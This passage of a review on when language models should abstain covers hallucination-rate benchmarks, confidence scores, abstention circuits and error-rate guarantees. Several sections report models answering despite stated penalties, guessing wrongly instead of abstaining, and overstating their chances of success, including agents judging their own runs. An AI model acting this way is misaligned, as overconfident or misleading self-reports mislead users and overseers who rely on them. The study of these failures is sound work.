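*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the January 2026 study in which models ignored the stated penalty for errors, also found that their decisions to answer didn't follow the confidence they reported. A model that reports 80% confidence and still answers when the penalty for an error is 100 points may be reporting its confidence accurately but not using it to decide whether to answer. The remedy in that case is to have an outside layer apply the confidence threshold, since better confidence reports alone wouldn't help.

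### AA-Omniscience and the "hallucination rate"

Recent figures for the leading models come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. Its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its questions have known answers, unlike most of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, so a model should abstain only when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis, and each model gets each question once.

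Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model got right. Say a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. But it was wrong on 10% of all questions and on 14% of the questions it answered (10/70). This last figure is the *risk* used elsewhere in selective prediction. A headline about "hallucinations" could use any of the three.

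The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which can be used to calculate figures its announcements leave out. In the table, "effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The shares of wrong and declined questions, Claude Opus 5.5's share right and Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures. All are rounded.

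| Model and effort | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | v1 | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | v1 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | v1.1 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | v1.1 | – | – | – | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | v1.1 | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | v1.1 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
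| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | v1.1 | – | – | – | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | v1.1 | – | – | – | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59%, so the figure does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. The same announcement ranks the model second to Claude Fable 5.2 for the share of questions answered correctly, which places that share between 65% and 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore wrong on roughly 12% to 21% of all questions.

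Claude Fable 5.2 shows why the hallucination rate is a poor way to rank models. It has the highest net score on the test, 67, yet by this calculation it guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, though there are fewer of those questions. The "wrong" column is a better guide to how many false statements will reach users, while the hallucination rate is more useful for judging what a model does when it doesn't know the answer.

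The Gemini models behave differently from the others. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon at high effort had the second-lowest hallucination rate of any model at the end of October, after Argon. It also answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon. Carbon at high effort answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Opus 5.5 (58% against 65%) but made less than a third as many errors.

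Press reports have given other figures for Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) also uses v1.1, but 4.2% fits the firm's figure for medium effort, not the 11% for high effort. Its phrase "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" also sounds like a share of all questions. Across Carbon's two settings, more reasoning went with more guessing, as it did for s1.1 in AbstentionBench, though one model at two settings is weak evidence.

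The rate also depends on the benchmark version. Argon's fell from 15% to 4% between v1 and v1.1 at the same effort level. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that for v1.1 it removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. A wrong answer key can make a model look as if it is guessing, so the revision may explain part of the drop. But GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%, and it isn't clear why Argon's changed so much more.

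Developers' own figures can differ even more. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% in early snapshots and 2% soon after publication. Artificial Analysis measured about 50% for the same model. OpenAI must be measuring something else, perhaps the share of false statements in ordinary use, so its figure can't be meaningfully compared with those in the table.

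Models have clearly improved on this kind of question. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, every model in the table with both shares available gives at least three times as many right answers as wrong ones. Much of that improvement could come from knowing more rather than abstaining better. Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6.2 models still give a wrong answer instead of abstaining on more than half of the questions they don't get right.

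### What guessing costs, and what caution costs

Voss cites a legal tracker that had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations had to pay more than $110,000. Wider use of AI and closer scrutiny by judges probably account for part of the increase. Nobody keeps a similar count of the times a model declined a question it could have answered, so excessive caution is much harder to see than harmful errors.

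The best available comparison is between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra on the older version of AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports nearly equal net scores, 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Per hundred questions, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones. If the two models knew the same facts, GPT-6 Astra's extra answers would have been right only slightly more than half the time.

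Whether those extra answers are worth having depends on the penalties. Answering raises the expected net score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Under the hospital's penalties of 100 for an error and 20 for an empty field, with partly right answers counted as abstentions, Argon's total penalty is 1,600 per hundred questions and GPT-6 Astra's is about 2,250. GPT-6 Astra has the lower total only if the penalty for an abstention is more than about 47% of the penalty for an error, which might be true for a quiz or a brainstorming session.

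These results don't show that Argon abstains too much. It got 5 percentage points fewer questions right than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, plausibly because it declined questions that the older model would have guessed correctly. It may also have less knowledge of these subjects. Separating the two explanations would require making Argon answer the questions it declined and counting how many it got right. The results also don't show that Argon is better at choosing when to answer, because the two models weren't compared at matched coverage.

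A model can get a low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing, which is honest but not very useful. On v1, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers. To get a rate that low, it must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't know the answer to.

AbstentionBench checks for excessive caution by measuring *precision*, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on recall. But precision depends on the proportion of questions that are unanswerable. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 6% of answerable ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, 91% of its abstentions are appropriate. If only one question in ten is unanswerable, which may be closer to ordinary use, the figure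 drops to 53%, and almost half of the abstentions are on questions that could have been answered.

Liu and colleagues tested Dynasor-CoT, an existing method that cuts reasoning short once a model's interim answers agree. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SUM, it raised abstention on unanswerable problems from 17% to 36% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 62% to 55%. Part of that drop may come from stopping too early rather than from abstaining. If a correct abstention and a correct answer count equally, the method improves the overall score only when more than about a quarter of the problems are unanswerable.

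Liu and colleagues' method reduces this trade-off by monitoring the model's hidden states and steering the model towards abstaining when those states indicate that a problem may be unanswerable. For the same Llama model, abstention on unanswerable problems rose to 61%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by only one percentage point.

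## Which signals separate right answers from wrong ones?

Liu and colleagues could monitor hidden states because they ran the models on their own machines. A hospital that rents a model over the internet gets the text and sometimes the token probabilities, but not the hidden states. Its choice of confidence score therefore depends on what it can see and how many times it will pay to run the model on each record. Most comparisons below use AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every right answer is ranked above every wrong one.

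### Scores from a single answer

Token probabilities give the score that needs the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them as it writes, but the provider has to release them. Suppose the model writes "warfarin 5 mg" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. Their product, 0.68, is the probability of the whole answer. Products shrink as answers get longer, even if every token is nearly certain, so many methods use the geometric mean instead (0.88 here). Both scores measure the probability of a particular wording, so a model can look unsure when it is only choosing between "warfarin" and "Coumadin", a brand name for the same drug.

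Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True), a method that uses the model to judge its own answer. A second prompt gives the model the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". This takes one short extra call and access to token probabilities. But a model that lacks a fact when it answers usually still lacks it when it judges the answer. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Origins of Stochasticity* that the score combines the uncertainty of the answer with that of the judgment.

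The hospital can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and uses only a few tokens, but the percentage may not reflect whether the answer is right. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 models that take images as well as text. On long, open-ended answers, the models' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

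### Scores from repeated answers

Disagreement among sampled answers suggests that the model may be wrong. The simplest score is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. It can be computed from the text alone, but deciding whether two answers match is harder for sentences than for numbers.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in its best-known form in 2024, groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. A second, smaller language model checks pairs of answers, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

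H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose that, for one patient record, seven of ten answers mean warfarin, two mean apixaban (another blood thinner) and one means no blood thinner at all. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Grouping by exact wording would have overstated the doubt. If four of the seven answers were "warfarin" and three were "Coumadin", the entropy would have been 1.28. This example counts answers, which requires only their text. The standard method also weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, so it requires those probabilities as well.

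If the model always misreads the note about the patient whose doctor is "holding" warfarin, all ten answers are "warfarin" and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. The entropy is also 0 for the first patient, who does take warfarin. No entropy threshold can separate the two records, and drawing a hundred samples instead of ten wouldn't help.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model's answers had near-zero semantic entropy on a substantial share of the questions, and these included both right answers and "confidently wrong" ones.

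Other agreement scores don't sort answers into strict groups. Deg averages the similarity between answers across all pairings and subtracts the result from 1 to get the uncertainty. If similarity is either 0 or 1, 54 of the 100 pairings in the warfarin example match (counting each answer with itself), so the uncertainty is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. EigV roughly counts the distinct meanings, of which there are three here, but allows for partial overlap. Neither score detects an error that the model repeats in every answer.

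All these scores take a lot of compute. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that semantic entropy takes 11 times as much compute as generating a single answer when it uses ten samples, and 6 times as much when it uses five.

### Classifiers that read hidden states

A probe can learn to predict correctness directly. Phillips and colleagues ran each model on questions with known answers, recorded its hidden states after it had read the question, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the model's answer would be right. Such a probe requires access to the network and labelled examples. Once trained, it adds almost no computation when the model runs.

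Entropy could not rank questions that tied at zero, but the probe gave them a range of scores, and the wrong answers often got the riskier ones. Phillips and colleagues then combined the two signals in a second small regression. On biomedical questions, the combined scores could bring the error rate of Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, down to 15% at a useful coverage, while the entropy scores alone could not. On the hardest set they tested, which had open-ended medical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not consistently bring the actual error rate closer to its target.

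This probe uses only the question, not the answer, so it would give the answers "warfarin" and "apixaban" the same score. A semantic entropy probe learns to predict from the question whether semantic entropy will be high, which avoids the need to sample answers. But semantic entropy is low when a model repeats the same error, so a probe trained to predict it will probably miss these errors too.

### Rankings change with the model and the task

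Ou and colleagues compared 16 scores on models that answered without writing out their reasoning. This selection of their AUROC figures covers TriviaQA and, in the last column, short programming tasks:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
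| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Agreement (Deg) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

On TriviaQA, P(True) is the best of these five scores for Qwen3-4B but no better than chance for Llama 3.2 3B, a model of similar size. Agreement shows the opposite pattern. On code, neither agreement score separates Qwen3-4B's right answers from its wrong ones, probably because two programs can look quite different and both work, or look alike and both fail.

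Ou and colleagues conclude that Deg and EigV perform best on average across models, tasks and seven metrics, followed by the plain probability of the answer. But a hospital using one model for one task needs the method that works best for that combination. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a single call to P(True) ranks answers better than Deg or EigV, which both require many samples.

Some of the comparisons are also doubtful. P(True) appears to do best for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but the rows for that test can't all describe the same answers. Most imply that the model was right about 4% of the time. At that accuracy, no ranking can have an AURC below about 0.83, yet P(True) is listed at 0.615. The model must have solved many more problems in the runs used to test P(True).

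Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy with their probe on TriviaQA and also found that the better score depended on the model. Entropy did better for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral 8B (0.82 against 0.75), the probe did better for Qwen3-4B (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied at 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B. Combining the two scores helped because they were only moderately correlated. The entropy figures are 0.07 to 0.09 higher than Ou and colleagues' for models of the same name and size, so the set-up of a test can matter as much as the choice of score.

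Answer length also affects how the signals compare. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, scores based on the meaning of repeated samples beat scores based on token probabilities by the widest margin on long answers. This makes sense because a long answer can be worded in many ways, and most of its tokens don't affect whether it is right. P(True) is an alternative that takes less compute.

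Nearly all these results come from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They are good evidence that no score is best in every setting, but they don't show which score would work best on a leading model of late 2026.

### How a model commits to an answer

The scores described so far show that a network often contains evidence against an answer it still gives. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three question sets, each containing both answerable and unanswerable questions.

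The *commit–abstain margin* measures whether a model is about to answer or abstain, just before the first token of its reply. At that point the model has a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and the rest begin an answer. The margin is the highest logit among the answering tokens minus the highest among the abstaining ones. A positive margin predicts an answer, and the sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

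The margin was lower for unanswerable questions and separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. In those cases, the evidence for abstaining was too weak to change the outcome.

Each layer of these networks contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable gate, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once while pushing every gate toward 1 and once while pushing every gate toward 0. Most gates moved as pushed. The circuit consists of the few components whose gates did not, typically about 5% of the total.

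Components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. Even when a model eventually abstained, the margin moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, then shifted sharply towards abstaining. When a model wrongly answered, this late shift was too weak to prevent it.

To test this account, Nguyen and colleagues amplified each group of components. Amplifying the abstaining group up to threefold cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Wrongful answers stayed well above zero even when this group was amplified a thousandfold, whereas extreme amplification of the answering group almost eliminated wrongful abstentions.

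The two labels are only approximate, though. Switching off the "answering" components turned far more abstentions into answers (31.7%) than answers into abstentions (3.4%), the opposite of the expected effect. It also made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question, so these components seem to represent that distinction as well as push the models towards answering.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the circuit's activity, which averaged an AUROC of 0.86 on test questions, compared with 0.78 for the margin alone. HaMI, an earlier classifier that uses the full hidden states, averaged 0.84, so knowing the circuit adds only a little to training on the network's internals. Semantic entropy averaged 0.53. One likely reason is that a model that abstains on every sample gets the same low entropy as one that gives the same answer every time.

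These findings concern questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so the circuit may not explain why a model gets someone's birthday wrong.

### Predicting success before trying

A score available before the model answers could let a system skip attempts that would fail. But when simply asked for one, models overestimate their success. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave models 490 maths problems and asked them to choose between solving each one and delegating it to a stronger system. Every model in all six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve more problems than it got right in a separate test, and some chose to solve nearly all 490.

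A model's attempt at a problem is a much better guide to whether it should solve or delegate than the problem alone. Yang and colleagues compared scores for Qwen3-4B by macro-F1, which weights "solve" and "delegate" equally, so always choosing "solve" scores badly. Scores computed from the problem alone reached at most 0.57. The lowest token probability in a single answer reached 0.76, close to agreement among five answers (0.78) and semantic entropy over five answers (0.75), so the four extra answers added almost nothing.

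Reinforcement learning can improve the prediction. After Yang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for choosing correctly between solving and delegating, it reached 0.80 without attempting the problem, using about 151 tokens per decision. To test whether the training taught models only which problems are hard for any model, they compared two trained Qwen models' choices on programming problems with each model's own success rate and that of an unrelated model. Each Qwen model's choices correlated with its own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for the unrelated model's, but with the unrelated model's at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for its own. So the models learned something about their own abilities, but the correlation is weak.

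Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks. All of them were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models generally predicted their success no better, except that overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models.

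In a second experiment, each model received nine tasks in a row as contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The model could solve about half of them and saw the result of each contract it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and roughly broke even.

The models' choices were close to rational given the probabilities they reported. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, by contrast, models failed to adjust when the penalty for an error changed. The two results may be compatible, because every contract here had the same stakes, and a model could act sensibly on its confidence at familiar stakes but fail to adapt to new ones.

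### Stopping partway through the reasoning

A score can also change as the model writes. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, update it at every token and stop the model once success looks too unlikely. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r. The rule is to stop and abstain as soon as

P(final answer right | question and text so far) < r.

This is Chow's threshold applied throughout the reasoning instead of once at the end. With the hospital's penalties, r is 0.8.

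A small probe on the last layer's hidden states estimates the probability. To train it, Davidov and colleagues had the model finish many solutions and labelled every position in each by whether the final answer was right. They compared the rule with methods that decide once, either before the first token or at a fixed point. Phi-3-mini solved 16% of the competition maths problems overall. When each method accepted only 10% of the problems, 64% of the answers the rule accepted were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 43% overall, the figures were 91% and 75%.

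These are large gains at matched coverage, but Phi-3-mini is still far from an ideal selector, which would have been right every time. Asking the models whether they could solve the problem barely helped. The probe also worked well on a maths dataset it hadn't trained on. On average, the model stopped in the first half of its reasoning, which saved computation.

However, the rule can stop too early. Suppose r is 0.8 and the current chance of success is 0.7. The next step is equally likely to confirm the solution, raising the chance to 1, or cast doubt on it, lowering the chance to 0.4. Abstaining now is worth 0.8. Waiting one step and then applying the rule is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Davidov and colleagues recognise this value of waiting, and their proof that the rule beats a later fixed checkpoint assumes that a low chance of success cannot recover before that checkpoint.

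Their objective also doesn't penalize token use, although saving tokens is the main reason to stop early. *OS-Pruner* (2026), a method for ending reasoning early and answering, penalizes each extra step and compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing. The paper proves that a fixed threshold can do arbitrarily worse than this comparison, even if the chance of being right is known exactly. So a hospital that pays for long reasoning should let its threshold depend on how much the next step could reveal.

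### Scores for an agent's whole run

An agent may need dozens of tool calls to complete a task, and seeing its own progress doesn't reliably help it predict whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues had ten models repair real software and estimate their probability of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete, so it separated successes from failures better. Confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they would fail too, and the separation became worse than at the start. Models that reasoned at length predicted their success no better than the others.

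Models are also overconfident when they judge finished runs. In one example from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model reviewed completed work and predicted success 77% of the time, when the true rate was 22%. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs tended to give the best calibration, but some overconfidence remained.

An external score doesn't have to rely on the agent's assessment of itself. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin track how the abstractness of the agent's reasoning changes during a run. They split the text into chunks, and a judge compares pairs of chunks to decide which is more abstract. A general plan, for example, would rank as more abstract than an edit to one line of code. A statistical ranking model turns the comparisons into a score for each chunk, and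 the scores form a curve over the run. A classifier built from decision trees then predicts failure from features of that curve.

The score predicted the failures of a software agent with an AUROC of 0.89. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin also had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt each of a set of science olympiad problems five times, and used the score to discard weak attempts. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.0%, which is about 40% of the gain possible from always picking a correct attempt when there was one. The score beat one based only on the length of the reasoning at every level of coverage.

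The method needs the reasoning text but no access to the model's internals, so it would suit a hospital that rents its model. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin's companion paper, *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, describes two cheaper ways to measure abstraction without a judge. But the signal failed on difficult multiple-choice science questions and on reasoning by Qwen3-30B. An AUROC of 0.89 for one software agent therefore doesn't guarantee the same result for another, so the classifier needs testing on logs from the agent it will monitor.

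## Can a confidence threshold guarantee an error rate?

A threshold can guarantee an error rate, but the guarantee holds only with a stated probability and only if future cases resemble the labelled cases used to set the threshold. A good record on past cases is not enough. In the hospital's batch of ten patients, three answers were accepted at a threshold of 0.90, and all three were right. But even if one in five accepted answers were wrong in the long run, three in a row would be right about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

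Choosing among thresholds makes this worse. People often pick the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate meets the target, but some thresholds meet it by luck. Zhou and Wang (2026) tested this practice in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using detectors of unusual machine sounds and AI-generated images. In synthetic trials with 200 labelled cases, the chosen threshold exceeded its declared error limit 49% to 73% of the time.

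### Adding a margin for bad luck

The standard remedy has four steps:

1. Hold back a calibration set of labelled cases that played no part in building the model or its confidence score.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count.
4. Do the same for other thresholds and use the most permissive one whose bound meets the target. If none does, certify nothing.

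Suppose a threshold accepts 300 of the hospital's 1,000 calibration records, and six of the 300 answers are wrong. The observed risk is 2%. The exact bound for such counts, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the error rate b at which six or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

Σ C(300, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)³⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j = 0 to 6.

Here C(300, j) is the number of ways to pick which j answers are wrong. The solution is about 3.9%. At that rate the hospital should expect nearly 12 errors, so six would be unusually few. The threshold therefore passes a 5% target but fails a 3% target. The true risk could still be 3% or lower, but these 300 answers can't rule out a higher one.

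The 95% confidence level means that if many hospitals each drew their own records and computed the bound this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below their true error rate.

The margin depends mostly on the sample size. One error in 50 answers and 60 errors in 3,000 both give an observed risk of 2%, but the bound is 9.1% for the first and about 2.5% for the second. Strict targets need a lot of data even if the model makes no mistakes. To support a 1% target with no errors, the hospital needs at least 299 accepted answers, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

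A simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed risk, where δ is the allowed chance of failure (0.05 here). For six errors in 300, it gives a bound of 9.1% instead of 3.9%. Both bounds are valid, but a hospital that used Hoeffding's would have to withhold many more answers to meet the same target.

### The price of trying many thresholds

The 3.9% bound holds for a threshold that the hospital chose before looking at the labels. If the hospital tries 20 thresholds, each one that is too risky has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of these passes can be much higher.

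The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 candidates, each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence. Six errors in 300 then give a bound of about 5.5%, so the threshold no longer meets the 5% target.

Two less conservative methods give the same protection. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes splitting the labelled data, choosing the thresholds on one part, freezing them and computing the bounds on another, so that the search can't bias the bounds. The other method is to fix the order of the tests in advance, from strict to permissive, and stop at the first failure. This can go wrong only by passing the first threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target, which happens at most 5% of the time, so δ doesn't have to be divided among the thresholds. The first threshold tested must accept enough answers to be able to pass. For a 5% target, that means at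 least 59 answers, even if none are wrong.

Some researchers skip the correction. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses an uncorrected search over pairs of thresholds in its main experiments and offers a corrected version as the theoretically valid alternative. Both kept errors under control on the datasets tested, but the mathematical guarantee covers only the corrected version.

### From image classifiers to language models

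*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought this kind of guarantee to deep networks. Its procedure sorts the calibration cases by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the exact bound at that threshold meets the target, the procedure tries a more permissive threshold next. Otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Halving the range each time takes about log₂(m) tests for m cases. For 5,000 images that is 13 tests, so the procedure divides δ by 13 instead of 5,000.

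The experiments allowed only a 0.1% chance that the true error rate would exceed the target. With a 1% target on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network accepted 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. ImageNet is much harder, and an answer there counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. The better of two networks met a 2% target while accepting 59% of the images.

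The procedure returns the last threshold it tested and its bound. If the confidence score ranks answers badly, that bound can be far from the target, so users have to check it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that binary search may fail to find a threshold that meets the target, because risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises.

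Two recent methods apply the four steps to language models. Wang, Duan and colleagues tested one of them, *COIN* (2026), on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), TriviaQA and a set of questions about images, with δ = 0.05. Average error stayed below the target on both text datasets, even when only a tenth of the data was used for calibration. On CommonsenseQA with a 15% error target, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than an earlier method, conformal alignment. This target was not very demanding, because the model got only about 16.5% of the questions wrong to begin with.

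COIN doesn't divide δ, on the grounds that risk normally grows as the threshold becomes more permissive. Its printed rule accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also meets the target, which resembles testing in a fixed order. Taken literally, the rule would never certify anything, because the strictest threshold accepts a single answer, and even if that answer is right, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%. A working version has to start at a less strict threshold.

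Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, call their method CIC. They tested seven models on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA with targets from 5% to 25%, using semantic entropy over ten sampled answers as the score. For each model they split the data in half at random 100 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. These are some of the results with the exact bound:

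| Dataset and model | Error rate with no abstaining | Coverage at 5% target | Splits with no valid threshold at 5% | Coverage at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 67% | 0 | 93% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |
| TriviaQA, Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66% | 0 | 87% |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4% | 86 | 13% |

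The coverage figures describe only the splits that produced a threshold, and the choice of bound greatly affected how many did. With Hoeffding's bound and a 5% target on TriviaQA, six of the seven models got no threshold in any of the 100 splits.

Average error in CIC's tests was nearly always below the target. The exceptions were Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA (5.5% against a 5% target) and Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA (5.7%), where only one split yielded a threshold. The theorem allows this because it limits how often bad thresholds occur across all splits, including those that yield no threshold, which count as successes. Bad thresholds can be more common among only the splits that yield one, and the difference is largest when few do.

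The proof also doesn't cover the experimental results in the table. The theorem divides δ by the number of thresholds, while the experiments use the full δ, with fixed-order testing as the justification. Fixed-order testing requires stopping at the first failure, but the printed algorithm scans every threshold and keeps the most permissive one that passes.

COIN and CIC can't be compared directly on how many answers their systems accept, because they define "power" differently. COIN uses it for the share of correct answers that the system keeps, while CIC uses it for coverage, the share of all answers that the system accepts.

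### Conformal abstention makes a different promise

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that derive guarantees from comparing a new case with held-back ones. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used it to decide when a model should abstain. Their guarantee limits accepted errors as a share of *all* questions, whereas risk is their share of accepted answers. The rule is to use the most permissive threshold for which

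(accepted errors + 1) / (calibration cases + 1) ≤ target.

Making the threshold stricter can only remove accepted errors from this count, so the method needs no correction for trying many thresholds and adds just one extra error as a margin. In the hospital's example, (6 + 1)/1,001 is 0.7%, so the threshold would meet a 1% target. That figure is correct, but it measures errors across all records, while a doctor looking at a form the system has filled in wants to know the error rate among filled-in forms. With a 2% target, the rule would allow 19 errors in 1,000 records. If the system accepted only 300 of those records, more than 6% of its answers would be wrong.

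The guarantee is also only an average over possible calibration sets. In the worst case, an average error rate of 1% could mean that one hospital in twenty gets a threshold that lets through errors on 20% of its records. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore tried versions of the guarantee that hold with high probability. With large calibration sets, the better ones performed about the same as the average guarantee.

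One experiment tested a Gemini Pro model on puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place, which the model often answered at length. The confidence score was the number of extra sampled answers that the model judged to match its main one. With 3,200 calibration questions and a 10% target error rate, the system abstained on 11% of questions and answered 6.5% of all questions wrongly. When the score was instead the probability of the whole answer, the system had to abstain on 22% of questions.

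In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) return to the error rate among accepted answers. They argue that because users can see whether a model has answered, they need to know how likely the answers it gives are to be right. Their method fixes the share of questions to answer and derives a lower limit on correctness among them. With a new score based on hidden states, it averaged 75% correctness across six datasets, the best of the methods they compared. However, the derivation uses the model's observed accuracy on the calibration set in place of its true accuracy, so it makes little allowance for an unrepresentative sample.

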